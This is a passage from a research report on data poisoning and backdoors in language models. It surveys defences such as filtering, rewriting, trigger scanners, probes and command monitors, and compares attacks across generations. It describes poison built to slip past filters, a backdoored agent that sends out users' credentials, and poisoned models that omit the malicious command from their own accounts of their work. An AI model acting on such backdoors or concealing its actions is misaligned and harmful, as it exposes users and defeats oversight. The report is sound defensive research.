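Suppose a training set has 100 million documents, a backdoor needs 250 poisoned ones, and an attacker gets 10,000 into the set. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 500, twice as many as the attack needs. To stop the attack, the filter must catch more than 97.5%. If it also mistakes 1% of clean documents for poison, the developer loses about a million clean documents. If the backdoor instead needed 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 documents, the attack would fail even without a filter.

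Poison can also look harmless. Hu's most effective documents stated the trigger and payload in ordinary technical prose, which leaves a filter little to detect. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to answer a secret prompt with a secret response without including either in the training text. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and benchmark scores didn't change noticeably.

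A developer who searched the data for the secret would therefore have found nothing. But the poisoned text was mostly nonsense, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of it. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They did not try to disguise the poison, but they warn that others might.

### Rewriting the data

A developer can rewrite every training example instead of choosing which ones to delete. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model do this before fine-tuning. For each example, their method finds similar texts in a harmless collection and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide.

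They tested five kinds of backdoor in four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor made the model obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The running times below are for one attack on the largest model and include rewriting, training and testing.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
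| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the training procedure | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| Storing the model's parameters less precisely | 71.5% | 4.7 minutes |

Rewriting with examples more than halved the success rate, but the triggers still worked almost a third of the time. The success rate ranged from 16.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 44.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Halloran and Bhatt prove that showing harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but their theorem doesn't limit how much poison gets through.

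The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Models trained on 5,000 examples, 2% of which taught them to obey harmful requests, obeyed 69% of such requests on average without a defence and 31% with rewriting. Rewriting a clean instruction dataset didn't lower the models' average benchmark scores.

This poison taught openly harmful behaviour, which a rewriting model can detect. Slanted text may be harder to clean. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages, most of the planted claims about brands remained.

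### Influence that no reader can see

Filters and rewriting work best when the harmful influence is in the meaning of the text. Subliminal learning, the effect behind the German-speaking number lists described earlier, shows that the influence can be elsewhere. In the original experiments, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the lists never mentioned them.

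The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting out as the same model. A toy example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model's fondness for cats depends on a parameter a, and the next number it writes is 2a + b. The teacher and student start with the same a and b, and then someone raises the teacher's a by 1, which makes its numbers 2 higher than the student's. Training the student to copy those numbers raises both its a and its b, because both affect the number, so the student becomes fonder of cats after seeing only numbers. In another model, the numbers might depend on parameters that have nothing to do with cats, so learning to copy the teacher's numbers would not make that model fonder of them.

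More generally, let d be a small change to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs change by about Jd. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, a training step of size η changes its parameters by about

η JᵀJd

The dot product of this change and d is η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. A small step towards the teacher's outputs therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the text is about. The cat-loving teacher had an extra instruction instead of changed parameters, so the calculation is only a rough guide to that experiment.

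Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

The need for a shared starting model would also limit an attacker who can't get a copy of the victim's starting model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that the original effect almost disappeared when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Qwen. Their own attack, however, worked across model families. Fine-tuning on short, ordinary-looking answers made models favour a chosen politician, country or religion, even though the answers never openly praised it.

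Draganov and colleagues then gave the filters information that a real defender wouldn't have. A language model told the target and how the attack worked flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A filter without that information flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. The same kind of filter caught every poisoned example in several other attacks, so the low rates weren't simply due to a bad filter. Spectral Signatures, one of the image-era detectors, didn't stop the attack either.

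Having another model paraphrase every answer usually weakened the attack without stopping it. Researchers asked each poisoned model to name its favourite in various categories. GPT-4.1 chose Ronald Reagan 80% of the time when the only defence was deleting a random tenth of the examples, and 60% after paraphrasing. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the rate fell from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but the drop for GPT-4.1 mini seems too large for that description.

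The attack is less suited to someone who can add only a few examples. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than the number, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer is therefore most at risk when fine-tuning on a whole dataset from one untrusted source.

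### Searching a finished model for its trigger

*Neural Cleanse* could search for a small patch by adjusting pixels gradually, but triggers in text are harder to find because they can be any sequence of words. *Competition Report* describes a trigger-finding contest held alongside a 2024 conference on machine learning security. The contestants knew that the models had backdoors and that the triggers made them obey harmful requests. A real search is harder, because someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what the trigger would make it do.

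A scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs no such information. It relies on three common features of backdoored models:

- They memorise their poison. Prompting a model with the markers from its chat template can make it repeat parts of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
- They react to the trigger in a recognisable way. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes very predictable.
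- They often respond to an incomplete trigger, so the search doesn't have to find the exact string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that other words could activate a backdoor.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs, all without any training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner outperformed two earlier ones, one of which had to know the payload in advance.

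Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it can miss some other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether poison leaks out of a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test sampled freely instead of using chat markers, so it isn't a full trial of Microsoft's method. But when the trigger is a topic or a tone, the model has no fixed string to repeat.

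Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched a model's parameters for the trigger without running the model. The method's top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on all 16 backdoors made by an attacker who had adapted to the method. Eight of those 16 models were used to check whether this adaptation weakened the backdoor, and the trigger still worked every time.

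False alarms are a practical problem for anyone scanning many models. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored. A scanner that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would report nine backdoored models and about 100 clean ones. Some scanners do worse. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labels clean models "suspicious" because of minor anomalies. The scanner's first test panel had only three backdoored models and five clean ones. An earlier version of the scanner flagged a harmless tutorial on a common text encoding.

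Pallakonda and colleagues compared several tests on the *SilentCall* backdoor, which makes an agent send out the user's credentials. Safety and factuality benchmarks didn't reveal it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a model trained only on the clean conversations.

Sampling at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, worked better. At the highest temperature reported, the poisoned models produced the malicious command on 2% to 4% of requests that didn't contain the trigger, while the clean model never produced it in 12,000 attempts. But the researchers recognised the command because they had written it. A defender would need some other way to spot it among the strange outputs that high temperatures produce.

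They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the parameters from the original model. By their main measure, the poisoned models had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one at the smaller size and about 1.5 times as far at the larger. To use this test, a defender has to train a clean model by the same recipe, which the publisher may not have described honestly. They had only one clean model for comparison at each size, so the results don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a clean model.

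### Reading and repairing the model's internals

A backdoor may be easier to detect when someone activates it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a model while the model processes a prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, researchers used probes to predict when deliberately backdoored "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the defender sets the threshold. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which such probes were brittle and very sensitive to the poisoning rate.

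A defender who can detect a trigger may not know how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the switch. The researchers could suppress the switch by removing certain features from the main stream of information between the model's layers. However, they knew the triggers and could compare the model's behaviour with and without them.

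Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors, since it weakened those that Zhan and colleagues tested but strengthened the one that Hu and colleagues had planted. A more targeted method, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activations and trains it to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this helped remove backdoors from the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

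### Checking what an agent does

A backdoored agent has to run a command to do damage on a user's computer. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest running agents in an isolated environment, giving them only the permissions they need, and checking risky commands before they run. The checks can be a list of allowed commands, a classifier or a person's approval, none of which requires the defender to find the trigger.

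If an agent that tidies a folder of reports can't read the user's passwords or connect to the internet, a hidden instruction to send the passwords to an attacker will fail. An agent that deploys software needs both kinds of access, so the defender has to judge each command individually.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that does this in two stages. A small classifier rates each command as safe, worrying or critical. A larger language model then reads the conversation behind each critical command and decides whether the user's request justifies it. On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. With the second stage, the monitor still caught every malicious command but flagged only 1.73% of the legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 legitimate commands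 a day would trigger three or four false alarms a day.

The perfect detection rate comes from a narrow test in which every malicious command contained the same payload. The researchers had trained the classifier on other commands, so it hadn't memorised this payload, but an attacker could choose a less conspicuous one. When a smaller language model acted as the judge in the second stage, it let through two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged.

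Reading an agent's own account of its work is much less reliable than checking its commands. With the malicious command in its history, more than 90% of the original model's replies mentioned the upload. At their most predictable setting, the poisoned models' replies never did. These models were trained on conversations in which the assistant ran the command without mentioning it.

### Biased answers

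Limits on commands can stop an agent from sending a file, but they don't stop a chatbot from praising a politician or recommending one company's products. They may also miss insecure code, which does no harm until someone runs it, perhaps on another computer. The defender has to test what the model writes when the text itself is the payload.

Draganov and colleagues tried this on a model they had poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan. They asked it simple questions about its favourite things and had another model judge whether something was wrong with the answers. The judge flagged the poisoned model in every test, but also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Petri, an automated tool that holds longer conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour, barely distinguished the two models.

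Direct questions worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. The model in that test favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, so an auditor who asked only about religion would probably have missed the bias.

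## What the four generations share and where they differ

In every case below except the label flips, the attacker wants the model to work normally on ordinary inputs.

| Case | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know | Goal | Amount of poison | Trigger at test time | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label flips (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues) | Labels | The training data and the learner | Worse accuracy | 20% of labels (100 of 500) | No | Not tested |
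| 2. *BadNets* (Gu and colleagues) | The whole training process | The training data and the network's design | Backdoor | 10% of the digit images | Yes | New final layers mostly disabled it |
| 2. Face recognition (Chen and colleagues) | Adds labelled photographs | Nothing about the model or data | Backdoor | 57 of about 600,000 images | Yes | Not tested |
| 3. *Poison Frogs*, frozen extractor (Shafahi and colleagues) | The pixels of one image | The extractor's parameters | One wrong answer | 1 of 1,801 images | No | Not tested |
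| 3. Latent backdoors (Yao and colleagues) | A whole public model | What the target looks like | Backdoor | Not comparable | Yes | Retraining the early layers removed it, but retraining the last ones completed it |
| 4. Reversed ratings (Rando and Tramèr) | Prompts and ratings | Nothing about the model | Backdoor | About 5% of ratings (2,100) | Yes | Smaller doses didn't survive reinforcement learning |
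| 4. Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Adds documents | Nothing about the model's parameters | Backdoor | 250 documents | Yes | Not tested, but clean training weakened a similar backdoor |
| 4. Agent command (Hu and colleagues) | Adds documents | Nothing about the model's parameters | Backdoor | 0.1% of tokens (about 500,000 documents) | Yes | Fine-tuning strengthened it |

Victims can easily notice a drop in accuracy, and according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), standard performance measures usually reveal availability attacks. The gibberish backdoor avoids this by making the model useless only when the trigger appears. Cinà and colleagues describe sponge poisoning, which avoids it by slowing a model down without making its answers worse, so a dishonest trainer could use it and still pass the customer's accuracy test.

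The attacks also differ in who supplies the trigger. In *BadNets*, somebody has to put a sticker on the sign. In virtual prompt injection and one version of the agent attack, ordinary users supply the trigger by asking about a topic or mentioning a file. These last two attacks don't fit NIST's statement, made in its chapter on classifiers, that backdoor attackers need control of both the training data and the test inputs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* describes attacks in which nobody needs to alter the input at test time as using an "identity trigger".

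The last column shows no trend across the generations. Later training can break the link between trigger and payload, as it mostly did with the Swedish traffic signs, or supply a missing part of the backdoor, as it did for latent backdoors and the command-line agent. To predict which will happen, a developer would need to know what the backdoor depends on.

### Why the amounts can't be ranked

Hu's agent attack used 5,000 times as many poisoned items as the label flips, but those items made up a 200 times smaller share of the training data. We can't tell from either figure which attack was more efficient, because the agent attack's count is of documents rather than labels and the datasets differ enormously in size.

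Shares of poisoned data can mislead even within one dataset, because the poison may be concentrated in a single class, as Chen's photographs were. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by whether they poison up to 10% of the data, up to 30%, or more, but these categories are too broad to help either. Except for the label flips, every attack in the table with a known amount would be in the lowest one.

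The payloads also differ in difficulty. *Poison Frogs* had to change how one photograph was classified. The label flips had to overcome what hundreds of correct examples had taught the classifier, and Hu's agent had to produce a particular command after three further stages of training. The definition of success also varies, from a rise in perplexity of more than 50 for the gibberish backdoor to one malicious command in 32 attempts for the agent.

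*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* suggests counting the poisoned training steps when attackers train and publish a whole model, but warns that this count may not be directly comparable with a share of the data.

Comparisons make more sense when the dataset and the type of model stay the same. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues needed about four times as many poisoned images when the labels were correct and the trigger was faint, which gives a rough idea of how many more images an attacker needs to hide the poison from a human checker. In language models, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish but not enough for Hu's agent attack. Both attacks poisoned pre-training data, so the difference must come from the payload, the later training or other details of the set-up, not the generation.

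### Old methods in new settings

If the generations were distinct kinds of attack, each method should stay in its own period. Many don't:

- *BadNets* tested its backdoor on a retrained network in 2017, before the attacks that supposedly introduced this problem.
- Jha, Hayase and Oh planted a backdoor in 2023 by changing labels alone. The method belongs to the first generation and the goal to the second.
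- Rando and Tramèr's annotator swaps the chosen and rejected responses, which is label flipping with a trigger added.
- The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used correctly labelled poison in 2008, before any of the four generations began.

The dates of the four generations seem to follow changes in how developers built models, and whom they trusted to supply data or training, more than new ideas among attackers. Label flipping made sense when small classifiers learned from labels that users or crowd workers supplied. Backdoors became a greater worry when people paid others to train large networks or downloaded finished ones. Web poisoning became practical once developers trained on text that nobody had read.

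That history explains why an old method can become dangerous again. Flipping ratings at random would probably do little to a chat model, but flipping them only when a secret word appears is far more effective. This attack wasn't possible until developers began training chat models on ratings.

### Has the attacker needed less and less access?

In some lines of research, later attacks required the attacker to know less. *Poison Frogs* needed the exact parameters of the victim's feature extractor, and Convex Polytope used a set of substitute models instead. Kurita and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the user's task, and Shen and colleagues dropped that assumption a year later.

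The attacker's assumed knowledge and control did not change steadily over the period. The SpamBayes attacker of 2008 could only send emails, while the label flippers who came later had perfect knowledge of the training data. In 2017, *BadNets* gave the attacker control of the entire training process, while Chen's insider could add only a few photographs. Publishers of poisoned models have at least as much control as the trainer in *BadNets*, and Zhan and colleagues were still studying this threat in 2026, when they tested backdoored models on software-engineering tasks.

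However, access isn't always harder to get for attackers with more control over training. A publisher has complete control and can upload a model to a public site without breaking into anything, though persuading people to use it is difficult. An annotator controls much less but has to be hired first. Ranking attackers by how much they control would therefore be a poor guide to which attacks are likely.

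### Sorting by goal, access or training stage

Recent surveys mostly classify attacks by their properties rather than by date. Cinà and colleagues group attacks by the attacker's goal and the way the attacker makes the poison, then match each group with the defences tested against it. They found around fifty defences tested against backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only eleven against triggers such as sunglasses or a changed facial expression, a gap that a chronological list would hide.

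Sorting by goal puts *BadNets* and Chen's insider together, even though the *BadNets* attacker controls everything and the insider almost nothing. The categories also have to be broadened for language models. A targeted attack on a classifier changes a label, but a chat model writes text, which can go wrong in many ways. Vassilev and colleagues add a goal for generative models, getting around the restrictions on what a model will do, and Rando and Tramèr's backdoor fits it well. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on a model's privacy, but Zhang and colleagues later poisoned models to repeat prompts that might be confidential.

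Cinà and colleagues instead group attacks by access, distinguishing between victims who train a model from scratch, those who fine-tune one, and those who leave the training to someone else. *BadNets* and latent backdoors both belong in the last group, though they are different generations in this report. This grouping is probably the most useful for a defender, because someone who receives a finished model can't filter its training data. But it doesn't show that only the latent backdoor depends on the user retraining the model.

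Zhao and colleagues sort attacks on language models by training stage, which shows a developer where to check the data and what training will follow, but hides how similar attacks at different stages can be. Their more general classification, by what the attacker alters, shows these similarities better and groups backdoors made with labels alone with ordinary label flipping. Their list of stages also includes misleading examples in a prompt and hidden instructions in a web page. Neither changes the model's parameters, so a developer who removed every poisoned training example would still be exposed to both.

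The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues combines several of these approaches. It classifies attacks by type of system, stage, goal, capability and knowledge, and the same attack can appear in several places. Backdoor poisoning of generative models, for example, appears under integrity, privacy and misuse. This is more accurate than forcing each attack into one category. But the taxonomy covers predictive and generative AI in separate chapters, which separates flipped labels from reversed ratings. A chronological account can show how the two are connected, as long as it doesn't treat each generation as unrelated to the ones before it.

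### The criticism that researchers assume too much access

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that much of the poisoning research on language models reuses older attacks without showing that anyone could carry them out. In their table of earlier work, 19 of the 30 entries assume an attacker who can add or change some of the data but has no access to the model. They point out that developers filter web text heavily, supervise the people who write and rate responses, and often keep their datasets private. Users who fine-tune a model usually collect the data themselves, and the datasets are small enough to check.

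They also argue that later training can dilute poison, so an attack tested right after the poisoned stage may look stronger than it would in the released model. They want researchers to show how the poison gets in and to measure its effect after stages the attacker doesn't control.

A similar objection applies to image classifiers. Cinà and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to lower a deep network's overall accuracy while keeping the labels correct must alter a large part of the training set. They doubt that many attackers could do so when the data comes from many different people.

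The strength of the criticism depends on where the poison enters. It is strongest for the instruction and preference data of large companies, where nobody has shown how an outsider could supply 5% of the ratings. He et al. suggest that attackers could pose as annotators, but several might have to cooperate. The criticism is much weaker for small developers who download instruction datasets, and it hardly applies to published models, because an attacker who publishes a poisoned model needs no access to anyone else's data.

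Researchers have directly measured attackers' access to web data. He and colleagues cite the attack on Wikipedia snapshots as evidence that poisoning pre-training data is practical, and some of Graf's planted comments got through the public filters for Dolma 3. Filtering makes web poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out, although commercial developers may have stricter filters.

The evidence on dilution is mixed. Fine-tuning greatly weakened Zhan's backdoors, but the backdoor in Hu's experiment became stronger. Hu poisoned only the pre-training data and used clean data in every later stage, which is close to the test that He and colleagues asked for.

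Documented attacks on real systems give the criticism some support. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in practice and list three cases. The first is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In the second, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. In the third, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, which made the service misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from user input after release, so the attackers could reach the training data by using the product. These cases look more like the attack on SpamBayes than anything in the later generations.

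The lack of a documented backdoor from web text is weaker evidence. A good backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary use, and few people outside the companies can search the training data for one.

Based on Graf's measurements, an outsider would need roughly 385 million attempts on randomly chosen pages to place 500,000 poisoned comments for Hu's agent attack, even if a short comment worked as well as one of Hu's documents. The gibberish backdoor, an easier payload, would take about 190,000 attempts. One person with commenting software might manage that many if spam filters and moderators didn't stop them.
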